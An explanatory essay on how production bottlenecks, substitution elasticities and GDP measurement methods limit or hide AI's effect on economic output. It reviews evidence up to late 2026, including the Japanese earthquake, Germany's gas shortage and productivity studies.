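On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. Japanese manufacturing output fell by about 15 percentage points within the month and returned to its trend in July. Boehm, Flaaen and Pandalai-Nayar (2015), in *Input Linkages and the Transmission of Shocks*, followed the American subsidiaries of Japanese companies, which rely on parts from Japan. The subsidiaries' output fell almost one-for-one with their imports. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 0.2 between different materials, and only 0.03 between materials and the firm's own labour and capital.

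Other American firms that used Japanese inputs could substitute more easily, with an elasticity of 0.42 to 0.62 between materials. The subsidiaries mostly bought from their own corporate groups, and presumably many of those parts had no other maker. In *Input Specificity and the Propagation of Idiosyncratic Shocks in Production Networks*, Barrot and Sauvagnat found the same pattern across natural disasters more generally, with customers losing the most output when the damaged supplier made something specific to them. Bahal, Jenkins and Lenzo (2022) estimate that a firm's sales growth is about three percentage points lower a year after a disaster hits at least one of its suppliers.

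The effect on whole economies was much smaller. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues estimate that the earthquake and its aftermath reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points. American manufacturing output fell by roughly one percentage point, and the shortage ended within months. Boehm and colleagues warn that their elasticities apply to a shock of this kind and length.

Germany's loss of Russian gas was larger and lasted longer. Russia supplied about 55% of Germany's gas imports in 2021. In March 2022, Bachmann and colleagues forecast in *What If?* that cutting off Russian energy would lower German GDP by 0.5% to 3%. Other economists and many industrialists expected far worse, and the economist Tom Krebs put the possible loss as high as 12%. Russia reduced deliveries through the Nord Stream pipeline in June and stopped them at the end of August.

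Moll, Schularick and Zachmann looked back at the episode in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). Germany replaced much of the gas with imports from other countries and cut its consumption by about 20%. Industry used 26% less and households 17% less. Production fell sharply in energy-intensive industries such as chemicals, but only slightly in industry as a whole, and the country had a mild recession.

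This wasn't a clean test of the forecasts. The winter was mild, the government spent heavily on support, and firms had about five months longer to prepare than they would have had under an April embargo. (Moll and Schularick also helped write the optimistic forecast.) But predictions that industry would collapse were wrong.

Much of the argument was about whether σ was zero or just very low. The CES formula shows why the difference mattered so much. The table is for a case in which an input makes up 1% of costs, its supply falls by 30%, and the supply of everything else stays the same.

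| σ | Fall in output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 0.05 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% |
| 0.2 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.43% |
| 1 | 0.36% |

A very small ability to substitute prevents most of the damage from a shortage, but it does much less to increase the gains from abundance. If AI supplied unlimited cognitive work and nobody changed jobs, output would not rise at all with σ at zero and would rise only about 5% with σ at 0.1. Germany's resilience is therefore good evidence that economies can survive shortages, but weaker evidence that they can make full use of a sudden abundance.

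### Ways around a bottleneck

German firms and households got around the gas shortage. Some factories changed their processes to burn other fuels, some chemical firms imported ammonia instead of making it from gas, and households turned down their heating.

The world as a whole can't buy the scarce step from elsewhere. The response of world output to AI therefore depends more on redesigning production, changes in what people buy, and research that makes the scarce step easier.

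Consumers can ease a bottleneck by changing what they buy, but only if they are willing to accept substitutes. Atalay cites a long-run estimate of 0.9 for the elasticity of substitution between agricultural products, manufactured goods and services, which measures how readily consumers switch between them. That is much higher than his estimate for industrial inputs, but because it is below 1, the share of spending on whatever remained expensive would still rise slowly.

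Redesign can have a much larger effect. The standard example is the electric factory, which the economic historian Paul David used in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity.

Thomas Edison opened his first central power stations in 1882. At the time, a typical factory had one large steam engine, which turned long overhead shafts connected to the machines by belts. The machines that needed the most power had to be near the engine, factories had several floors to limit the length of the shafts, and the whole system turned even if only a few machines were in use.

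In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel, but the building and the order of work stayed the same.

The larger gains came from putting a separate motor on each machine. Factories could then spread out on one floor, in lighter and cheaper buildings, with machines arranged in the order materials moved between them. Workers could stop one machine for repairs without stopping the rest. But a firm with a sound old building had little reason to abandon it, and engineers and architects first had to learn how to design the new factories.

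Electric motors provided just over half of factory power by about 1920, nearly 40 years after the first power stations. Over the next decade, TFP growth in American manufacturing was about five percentage points a year higher than in the decade before. David attributed roughly half of that increase to the spread of electric motors.

The factories of the 1920s were far from fully automated, and even in 1950 people did most of the tasks in American business. Factory layout had been the bottleneck holding back electricity, and firms removed it without any machine that could do everything a worker did. The case shows that a technology can have a large effect long before it is general, at least within one sector, but that the effect can take 40 years to appear.

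### Costs that come before gains

Redesign is expensive, and firms pay for it before they benefit. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson explain how this can make a useful technology appear to reduce productivity at first.

Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 employees off their usual work for two years to reorganise production around AI. Sales fall by 10% with the same number of employees, so measured productivity also falls by 10%. The ten employees are producing a better way of working, which is valuable, but statisticians mostly don't record it as investment in the national accounts. If sales later rise to 20% above their original level, statisticians will attribute the whole rise to higher productivity, although part of it is the return on those two years of work. On a chart, measured productivity dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

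Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American TFP was 15.9% higher than the official measure by the end of 2017, after adjusting for unrecorded investment linked to research, software and computer hardware. Software had the largest effect.

The J-curve is easy to misuse because any disappointing result could be the bottom of the J. People can test it by checking whether firms in the dip are spending a lot of time and money on reorganisation. A firm that has bought AI subscriptions and changed nothing else has no reason to expect the upward part of the curve.

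### Aiming research at the scarce task

Coey mainly criticizes Jones and Tonetti for treating innovation as generic, with a single stock of ideas that raises productivity across all tasks. But in reality a bottleneck attracts inventors, because anyone who removes it can make a lot of money. Economists call this directed innovation.

Oberfield and Raval found that if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is below 1 with existing technology, allowing innovation to respond to prices moves it towards 1, but not past 1. If the same holds for tasks, directed innovation loosens bottlenecks without turning complements into substitutes. The effect could still be large. If σ rose from 0.3 to 0.7, the gain from unlimited cognitive work would rise from 19% to 158%, even if nobody changed jobs.

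The historical record is less encouraging. As American spending shifted towards slowly improving industries, inventors had more reason to work on them, yet the Baumol effect still slowed growth, so high rewards evidently don't guarantee that inventors will remove a bottleneck. Coey could reply that earlier inventors lacked a tool as flexible as AI.

He also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way to do a task, alongside people and ordinary capital. The number of people grows slowly, but investment could increase the number of digital workers as fast as firms can build chips and power stations. Formally, a digital worker is another kind of machine, and Jones and Tonetti already let machines take over tasks. The important difference is that a better AI model might take over thousands of tasks at once, while earlier machines mostly took them over one at a time.

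Bayesian Investor's argument is mainly about speed. He expects growth to reach at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest of Jones's scenarios that he discusses, because he thinks machines will take over the remaining tasks sooner. Jones's examples of tasks that may resist automation for decades include running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any such tasks that growth requires, and doubts that expanding production requires the others.

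That last point seems only partly right. A robot factory can probably expand without kindergarten teachers. But if parents still insist on human teachers when everything else is cheap, the Baumol effect will slow GDP growth. If they are happy to buy other things instead, that means σ was not low to begin with.

### Do old estimates apply to AI?

The estimates for capital and labour come from a time when machines could do only certain tasks. If a law firm's wages rose in 1995, it could buy faster computers but not a machine that drafted contracts. AI changes what firms can buy and could make capital a much better substitute for labour than before, so the old estimates are a poor guide to how many workers AI can replace.

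They may be a better guide to how much people want of one product when another is scarce. A house needs both a design and wiring, whether people or machines provide them. AI doesn't obviously change that, although it could lead to houses that need less wiring.

The prices in Atalay's data usually moved by only a few per cent a year relative to the prices of other inputs. We can't use an elasticity estimated from such small changes to predict what would happen if the price of a task fell by 99.9%. People might find uses for it that didn't appear at any earlier price, or they might run out of uses entirely.

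Coey raises a similar doubt about research. Jones and Tonetti's forecasts assume that the relationship between research spending and new ideas will stay as it was. Coey suggests that AI might change this relationship by helping scientists find and combine earlier work or choose better experiments. He admits that suggesting extensions to a model is much easier than building them.

### Limits that money can't easily remove

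Some bottlenecks exist because of laws or physical processes, so better technology elsewhere does little to ease them. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine on 13 January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Instant design would have brought authorisation forward by two days, because nearly all the remaining time was spent on testing, manufacturing and review.

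The same example shows that such limits can change. New vaccines had usually taken around ten years. Governments and companies cut this to 11 months by overlapping the stages of testing, building production lines before they knew whether the vaccine worked, and reviewing data as it arrived. However, they couldn't find out how well the vaccine protected people after six months without waiting that long.

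Waiting times and limited capacity affect output differently. If every new drug has to wait a year for approval but any number can wait at once, each drug arrives a year later and the number of new drugs can still grow without limit. If the regulator can review only 50 drugs a year and AI helps companies submit 500, the first year ends with a backlog of 450, which would take nine years to clear. Hiring more reviewers, or letting AI do part of the review, would shorten the queue but not a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

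Electricity involves both kinds of limit. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 took nearly five years to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, up from less than two years in 2008. Much of that time was spent on studies, permits and waiting for grid upgrades. More AI could speed up the studies, but it also increases demand for power.

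Laws can last much longer than technical obstacles because the people they protect may want to keep them, but laws can also change overnight. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that regulation could keep AI from raising GDP much until very late. His argument depends on governments keeping such limits even as the cost of doing so rises.

Fixed waiting times matter most when each improvement builds on the last. Suppose each generation of a machine is 20% better than the one before, but needs two years of testing before work on the next can begin. After 20 years there have been ten generations, and the machine is about six times as good. An AI that designed each generation in an afternoon could not improve on that unless it shortened the tests, ran several designs through them at once, or made each generation more than 20% better.

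## Could output rise without the statistics showing it?

Bottlenecks are one reason a better technology may do little to raise real GDP. Another possibility is that people do get more, but the statistics don't show it. How much growth the statistics can leave out depends partly on how statisticians combine goods whose output grows at very different speeds.

### Adding photographs to haircuts

Statisticians weight each good's growth by its share of spending:

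growth in real GDP = s₁ × growth in good 1 + s₂ × growth in good 2 + …

If a good accounts for 20% of spending, producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real GDP. Spending shares change, so statisticians keep updating them, a method called chain weighting. The American version, which dates from 1996, calculates each period's growth once with the old prices and once with the new ones, takes the geometric mean, and multiplies the results together over time (Whelan 2000, *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data*).

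Suppose people buy only photographs and haircuts. They start with 100 photos at $1 each and five haircuts at $20 each, so photos are half of spending. In each of the next three decades, the number of photos grows tenfold and their price falls by 95%. The number and price of haircuts don't change. The last three columns show real GDP calculated in three ways, each starting at 100.

| Year | Photos | Price of a photo | Photos' share of spending | Chain-weighted | At first-year prices | At final-year prices |
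|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $1 | 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 5 cents | 33% | 260 | 550 | 100.1 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 0.25 cents | 20% | 477 | 5,050 | 101.2 |
| 30 | 100,000 | 0.0125 cents | 11% | 676 | 50,050 | 112.5 |

The number of photos grows by 26% every year. This adds about 12% to chain-weighted GDP in the first year but less than 3% in the last, because people spend less and less on photos.

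A collapsing price doesn't by itself reduce a good's weight. In *Using Chain-Weighted NIPA Data*, Jones (2002) gives an example in which people always spend half their income on computers and half on oranges. Computer output grows by 10% a year and orange output doesn't grow, so real GDP grows by 5% a year, however cheap computers get. The weight of photos falls in the table because σ is below 1.

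Using one year's prices throughout would be simpler, but measured growth would depend heavily on the year chosen. Whelan calculates that the American economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at 1995 prices, 18.8% at 1980 prices and 37.4% at 1970 prices. The 1970 prices value computing power as if it were still as scarce as in 1970. Chain weighting, which updates the prices each year, puts growth in 1998 at just under 4%.

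### Does real GDP ignore revolutions?

Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, notes that American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960. He estimates that several things on his desk, such as his laptop and smartphone, would each have cost at least a hundred times an average annual income in 1960, if anyone could have made them at all. He concludes that "real GDP growth mostly tracks production of goods which aren't revolutionized".

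In Wentworth's example, an economy makes equal amounts of apples and brass at the same price. Then brass becomes ten times cheaper and people use five times as much. Output triples when measured at the old prices but rises by only 36% at the new ones. Wentworth argues that statisticians use recent prices, so they give almost no weight to whatever has become cheap.

That is too strong for countries that use chain weighting, which include the United States and nearly all other rich countries. The American formula would show output doubling in his example. Wentworth acknowledges that American statisticians chain their figures, but thinks the lesson is much the same over long periods. The photo example only partly supports him. Chain-weighted GDP rises nearly sevenfold, compared with 12.5% at final-year prices, because growth in photos gets a large weight while people still spend a lot on them,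 and little weight only later.

He also argues that real GDP would look smooth even after AI caused a massive jump in production. This doesn't follow with chain weighting. If the whole photo boom happened within a year, measured GDP would rise 24-fold that year.

Readers of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* disagreed about whether a good should count for less in GDP as it gets cheaper. One argued that it should, because transistors in 1960 planned the paths of spacecraft, while many of today's extra transistors help people watch short videos. Another pointed out that wine made in 2058 can't be bought at any price until then, so its cost will fall from infinity to a few dollars that year, which will hardly transform anyone's life. Wentworth replied that the billionth iPhone is worth much less than the tenth, so valuing them all at the current price underestimates what iPhones contribute.

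A price reflects the value of the last unit sold, so GDP leaves out consumer surplus, which is the difference between what people would have paid and what they did pay. This is true of every good, including tap water. People who say that GDP misses the benefits of technology may therefore mean either that statisticians measure output badly or that output is a poor measure of how well people live. Better statistics would solve only the first problem.

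### How much output do the statistics miss?

Statisticians try to count improvements in computers as extra output. They estimate how much buyers pay for features such as speed and memory, and adjust the price when those features improve. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) notes that the American consumer price index for computers fell by three-quarters between 2005 and 2018, although shoppers didn't pay three-quarters less. A family that spent the same amount on computers in both years would be counted as buying four times as much in 2018.

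These adjustments can be late or too small. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) cites Jerry Hausman's finding that American statisticians overstated telephone inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because they were slow to include mobile phones. It also cites evidence that official figures substantially understated the fall in computer chip prices. But even a large error in one industry has a small effect on the total. If telephone services were 2% of spending, correcting Hausman's error would add only about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth in real consumption.

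Free products are harder to count because they have no price to adjust. Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-authors are developing a measure called GDP-B, with B for benefits, by asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up a product such as a free app. The surveys can value products that add nothing to sales, but they also capture consumer surplus, so the result includes more than output missing from the statistics.

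Free products would have to become much more valuable every year to change the growth rate noticeably. Adding one percentage point to American growth for a year takes about $300 billion of new benefits, or more than $1,000 per adult. Keeping growth that much higher the next year would take another $300 billion on top of the first, because a benefit that stays the same adds nothing to growth.

Goldman Sachs estimated that AI had added about $160 billion to American output since 2022, but that official figures included only $45 billion of it (reported in Fortune, 2025). The missing amount, about $115 billion, equals about 0.2 percentage points of growth a year. The estimate starts from the revenue of companies that sell AI and the equipment for it, so it doesn't measure how much more productive AI has made its users.

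Korinek and McKelvey's figures are far larger. They estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance fell by about 94% a year, after allowing for AI models' longer answers. Americans' spending on computing for AI rose by 142% in 2025, to $219 billion, but quality-adjusted AI output rose by more than 2,000%.

"AI GDP" is the value of AI services and model training minus inputs such as electricity and labour. By one estimate, it was about $250 billion in 2025, or 0.8% of American GDP, and had grown almost 28-fold in a year after adjusting for quality. If all the improvement in quality had passed directly into final output, American growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025.

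Korinek and McKelvey call the four-point estimate an upper bound, and the true figure is probably much lower. Most AI output is an input to other products, so its value depends on what firms do with it. The adjustment also relies on benchmark tests, which may overstate the gains because many people use a powerful model for jobs that a weaker one could do. Chain weighting becomes unstable when a product changes this fast: by their figures, the increase in AI GDP during 2025 was worth about 9% of American GDP at 2024 prices, but only 0.8% at 2025 prices. Both answers are defensible, and the four-point estimate lies between them.

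### Could missing output explain past slowdowns?

Korinek and McKelvey agree with Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016) and Syverson (2017) that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. If uncounted digital goods explained the slowdown, it should have been worse in countries where people used more of them, but it wasn't.

If American output per hour had really kept growing at 2.8% a year after 2004, instead of slowing to 1.3%, the official figures for 2016 would have omitted output worth about 19% of the recorded total, on top of anything they already omitted in 2004. The errors in telephone and chip prices are far smaller than that.

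Korinek and McKelvey think mismeasuring AI could noticeably change headline GDP in the future, but they don't claim that it does today. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so people's time and attention limited the gains. AI could replace labour altogether, which might remove this limit. This possibility is a reason to improve the statistics now, but it isn't evidence that an unmeasured boom is already under way.

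### New goods and slower growth

Trammell calls free goods, home cooking and similar omissions "mere measurement issues". He argues that real GDP could be a poor guide to prosperity even if statisticians measured every price and quantity perfectly.

His model begins with an economy that produces only food. The benefit, or utility, that people get from each good is

u(c) = ū + (c + c̄)^(1−θ) / (1 − θ), where θ is greater than 1

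Here c is the amount they consume, and c̄ is a constant that makes the benefit zero when c is zero. As c grows, the fraction shrinks towards zero and the benefit from apples approaches a ceiling, ū.

Suppose an economy produces only food, and both food output and real GDP grow by 5% a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. At first people spend almost nothing on quartets, so GDP growth barely changes. Once there are enough quartets to affect GDP, their number grows by only 1% a year. Extra food is worth less and less to people who already have plenty, so their spending shifts to quartets. When quartets reach 20% of spending, real GDP grows by 4.2% a year, and when they reach 80%, by 1.8%. In the long run, growth approaches 1%.

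People have as much food as they would have had if nobody had invented quartets, and they have music too. They are better off in every year, but real GDP ends up lower than it would have been without the invention. If growth averages 3% a year for 50 years instead of 5%, real GDP rises 4.4-fold instead of 11.5-fold. If the quartets then disappear, people have the same food as in a world that never had music, but measured GDP falls further below that world's. Real GDP therefore depends on the order of events as well as on what people end up with.

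This result assumes that people buy things in different proportions as they get richer, which they do in reality. A billionaire spends a much smaller share of income on basic food than someone who is starving. Economists call preferences homothetic if the proportions stay the same as income rises. If everyone had the same homothetic preferences, real consumption would rise exactly in line with a consistent measure of well-being, and the order of events wouldn't matter.

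For growth to slow, output of the new good must also grow more slowly than output of the old one. If the number of quartets grew by 10% a year, inventing them would eventually speed up measured growth. Trammell suggests that output of new goods might grow slowly because researchers have to divide their time among more products, and because firms that learn by producing learn less while they make only a little. Both reasons are plausible, but computer chips were once a new good and their output grew extremely fast.

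Trammell's most extreme example is based on books. Anyone can now read the *Canterbury Tales* online for nothing, so people spend their money on new books instead. In the model, every good eventually becomes free. Let i be the time left until that happens to a particular good. People then buy −log(i) of it, and

share of spending × growth rate = (−4i log i) × (−1/(i log i)) = 4

Every good that people still pay for contributes equally to growth. Total growth stays at 4 per unit of time, or 4% a year if a unit is a century, even though output of every good eventually becomes unlimited. *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (Horii, 2025) also explains steady GDP growth through a constant flow of new goods.

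This resembles the Baumol effect, but it doesn't require any task that only people can do. In an interview with Epoch AI, a research organisation, Trammell says that measured growth might therefore stay modest for a while even after full automation. He would find it "pretty weird" if growth stayed indefinitely as low as it is now.

### Welfare and power

Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, try to measure living standards without GDP. They start from the extra pay that people want for dangerous work. If workers want $1,370 more a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, the "value of a statistical life" is $13.7 million, the figure that the US Department of Transportation uses. This value rises when people have better lives to lose, but also when an extra dollar matters less to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two:

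growth in lifetime well-being = growth in the value of a statistical life + discount rate − interest rate

The discount rate is how much less people care about the future with each year of delay. For the United States from 1940 to 2024, one version of the calculation gives growth of 6.0 + 1 − 4.7 = 2.3% a year, or a sevenfold rise. Another version gives a fivefold rise, while the usual method, based on consumption, gives only about a doubling.

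These results depend heavily on the interest rate used. If the correct rate is four percentage points above the rate on short-term government debt, lifetime well-being has fallen by more than half since 1940. Even in the Trammell and Jones version that gives a sevenfold rise, well-being fell by 0.5% a year from 1980 to 2024, when personal computers and the internet arrived. The method shows that GDP could greatly understate improvements in people's lives, but it doesn't establish that GDP has done so for computers.

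A very valuable invention could even reduce output. One reader of Wentworth's essay imagined a cheap pill that gives everyone 30 more years of healthy life. Sales of the pill would add little to GDP, while much of the health care industry would lose its customers. Measured output might fall until the industry's former workers found other jobs. The statistics would measure output correctly, even though everyone would still want the pill.

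GDP is also a poor measure of power. A country that built ten million armed drones for $100 each would add $1 billion to its GDP, about as much as building 2,000 houses for $500,000 each would add, but the drones would probably increase its military power more.

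## How far has AI moved output by late 2026?

Official figures show no sign that AI has already raised output by as much as 10%, and measurement errors are too small to hide a gain that large. AI does make people much faster at many individual tasks, but the gain is smaller for a whole job, smaller still for a firm and smallest for the whole economy.

### Individual tasks

The best evidence comes from trials that randomly assign who may use AI. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, by aleximas, reviews the research published up to March 2026.

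In one of the largest trials, Gommers and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women in Swedish breast cancer screening to have their scans read either by two radiologists, as usual, or with AI support. AI reduced the number of readings by 44%, and radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group, compared with 262 in the other group.

Cui and colleagues (2025) combined three trials with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers with an AI tool completed 26% more pull requests (code submitted for review). But the success rate of builds, which turn code into a working program, fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra code was probably worse.

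Becker and colleagues (2025) at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, got the opposite result. They gave 16 experienced developers a total of 246 tasks on established projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each task. The developers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The sample was small and the tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's AI. The misjudgement matters more, because many estimates of AI's benefits rely on self-reported time savings.

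When more of a task gets done, people don't always value the results as much. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) found that the number of new books tripled between 2022 and 2025 while their average quality fell. In each category, the 100 most successful releases each month were no better than before.

### Jobs

Suppose a software developer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI makes that part 26% faster. By Amdahl's law, the whole job gets 6.6% faster. If developers do 3% of the work in an economy, total output rises by about 0.2%. The shares are illustrative, but they show why a large gain in a trial can be hard to detect in national statistics.

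Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) surveyed American workers about all their tasks, not just the ones that suit AI. Those who used generative AI said it saved them 5% to 6% of their working hours. Averaged over all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4%, or less than seven minutes of an eight-hour day. The average is probably higher now. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, though only 16% used it daily.

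Saved time raises output only if people use it to produce something. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in AI-exposed occupations to official records. In firms that provided chatbots and training, 19% of workers said AI saved them more than an hour a day. But two years after the launch of ChatGPT, AI had no detectable effect on earnings or recorded hours, and the data ruled out average effects above 2%. Earnings and hours don't measure output, so these workers may have produced more without earning more, or they may have spent some of the saved time on longer breaks.

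Firms can instead use the saved time to hire fewer people. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 fell 15% to 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to others. The cause is uncertain because Frank and colleagues (2026) found that unemployment risk in exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed. If AI did cause the fall, total output rises only when the young people who weren't hired do something productive elsewhere.

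### Firms

About 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025, according to Census Bureau data in Allen (2026), *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*. By December 2026 the share was a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Other surveys give much higher figures, such as the 69% of businesses reported in American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence*, from a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. The Census Bureau asks about use in the previous two weeks, and large firms use AI more than small ones, so the wording of the question and the mix of firms both affect the results.

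Firms can use AI without benefiting from it. In the four-country survey, more than 80% of firms said AI had not affected their productivity or employment over the past three years. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

Profit is an imperfect guide to output, though. If every bakery in town buys the same icing machine, competition will probably lower cake prices, and customers will get most of the benefit. A firm can also raise its profit by taking customers from a rival, without adding to total output. Fang and colleagues (2025) ran seven experiments in online retail and found that customer-service chatbots raised sales by 16%, but some of the buyers might otherwise have bought the same thing from another shop.

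*AI, Productivity, and Work*, a survey of American finance chiefs by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), describes AI use as widespread but shallow. It finds that the gains come mainly from new products and better ways of reaching customers, not from cutting costs. According to aleximas's summary, AI raised revenue per worker in 2025 by about 0.8% in finance and high-skill services and about 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The executives expected gains roughly twice as large in 2026. They also thought AI had raised their firms' productivity considerably more than revenue implied.

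Aldasoro and colleagues (2026) estimate a larger effect from data on more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024. They find that adopting AI makes firms 4% more productive on average. Because adopters may have been better run to begin with, the researchers matched each European firm to similar American firms and used the American firms' AI adoption to isolate the effect. If adopters produced half of Europe's output, a 4% gain would raise total output by 2% over several years.

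Only one of these experiments randomised access to AI across whole businesses and measured their profits. Otis and colleagues (2023) gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser based on GPT-4, and the rest a standard business guide. After five months, average revenue and profit did not differ between the two groups. Businesses that had been doing well did about 15% better with the adviser, while those that had been doing badly did 8% to 10% worse. A large company using AI in 2026 is a very different business with a very different model, but the result shows that good advice can do little for someone who can't act on it or can't tell it from bad advice.

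### Building AI is not the same as using it

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. A server counts as investment because it lasts for years, so buying one adds to this sum at once, even if nobody uses it. A firm's subscription to an AI model usually counts as an input, like a bakery's flour, so it raises GDP only if the firm sells more or better products.

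Suppose a company builds an American data centre, spending $40 million on local construction and $60 million on imported servers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so American GDP rises by $40 million. Statisticians subtract the imports because the investment figure includes servers that another country produced.

Importing a server does not in itself change American GDP, because the accounts add the purchase as investment and subtract the same amount as an import. Some economists argue that much of the spending on equipping data centres drags American growth down, according to ColoradoBiz, but that counts the subtraction and leaves out the investment.

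American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (about 1.1% over the three months), up from 2.2% in the second, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Business spending on equipment rose at a rate of 21.8%, while imports of all kinds subtracted 2.58 percentage points from growth, according to Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026).

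Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth in that quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted. The net contribution, excluding the construction of data centres and power stations, was therefore close to zero.

Estimates for whole years are higher. Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, estimates that AI investment added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in 2025 and expects a similar contribution in 2026, according to CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026). Morningstar's *US Economic Outlook* (2026) puts the 2025 contribution at 0.4 points.

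The national accounts do not separate AI from other spending, so any estimate of its contribution to output requires judgement. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, add up spending on software, data centres, power facilities and computers, then adjust for trade in computers. They find that the net contribution varied greatly from quarter to quarter. Their total includes ordinary office computers and leaves out communications equipment, some of which goes into data centres.

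Investment adds to growth only while it is rising. Capital Economics expects spending by the biggest data-centre companies to double to about $800 billion in 2026 and reach $1 trillion in 2027. Spending would therefore rise by about $400 billion in 2026 and $200 billion in 2027, so its direct boost to growth would halve. Wall Street forecasters expect the American economy to grow by 2.6% in 2026 and by 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, partly because AI investment will grow more slowly, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* (2026).

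The boom also has indirect effects on output, some positive and some negative. CBS News reports that rising share prices have encouraged richer Americans to spend more. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that demand from data centres has pushed up the prices of memory chips and other inputs enough to raise overall inflation. Part of the increase in data-centre spending therefore reflects higher prices rather than more equipment, and other chip buyers have to pay more or go without.

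Imports cancel out in world GDP, because one country's imports are another's exports. An American data centre full of Taiwanese chips therefore raises world GDP by its full cost if the workers and factories that produced it would otherwise have been idle. World GDP is roughly $120 trillion, so a $400 billion increase is about a third of one percent. The contribution in 2026 is probably smaller, since many of those people and factories would have produced something else, and some of the money goes on land, higher prices and things unrelated to AI. Soto and colleagues note that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the physical assets of Amazon, the largest spender, at the end of 2025.

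### Productivity in the official figures

If AI use is raising output, output per hour worked should grow faster. The table combines figures from The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), the Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

| Period | Annual growth in American output per hour |
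|---|---|
| 2007 to 2019 | 1.5% |
| Late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

Growth has been faster than in the 2010s. It reached an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, and that figure may be revised upward because it came out before the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%.

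Economists disagree about whether AI caused the pickup in productivity growth. In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off had become visible, citing his estimate that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025. Jason Furman, who had been sceptical, came to agree in March. Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think AI's effect is still small and that most of the pickup came from causes that predate generative AI.

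The timing supports Carollo and colleagues. Much of the faster growth came before many firms used AI, and growth slowed between 2024 and late 2026 while AI use spread. AI may still have raised productivity, since something else could have slowed it at the same time.

Comparing industries helps separate AI's effects from those of forces that act on the whole economy. Soto and colleagues divide American industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance and information, but each group's trend has changed little over time. A widening gap between their growth rates would have been better evidence that AI was raising productivity.

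Together, the surveys and statistics are consistent with a gain in American output of anywhere from almost nothing to about 2% since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. The United States produces about a quarter of world GDP, so even a 2% gain there would add only about 0.5% to world output unless other countries gained too. The IMF's figures show no acceleration in world growth so far.

### Forecasts and their arithmetic

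Most forecasts for the next ten years use Hulten's theorem. They multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the saving on that share. Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) is the best-known example. He assumed that AI could affect 19.9% of tasks by value and that firms would find it worth using in 23% of those. It would then lower the cost of each task by 14.4%, mostly by saving labour:

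19.9% × 23% × 14.4% = 0.66%

This is the total gain in TFP over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* quotes a slightly higher figure of 0.71%.

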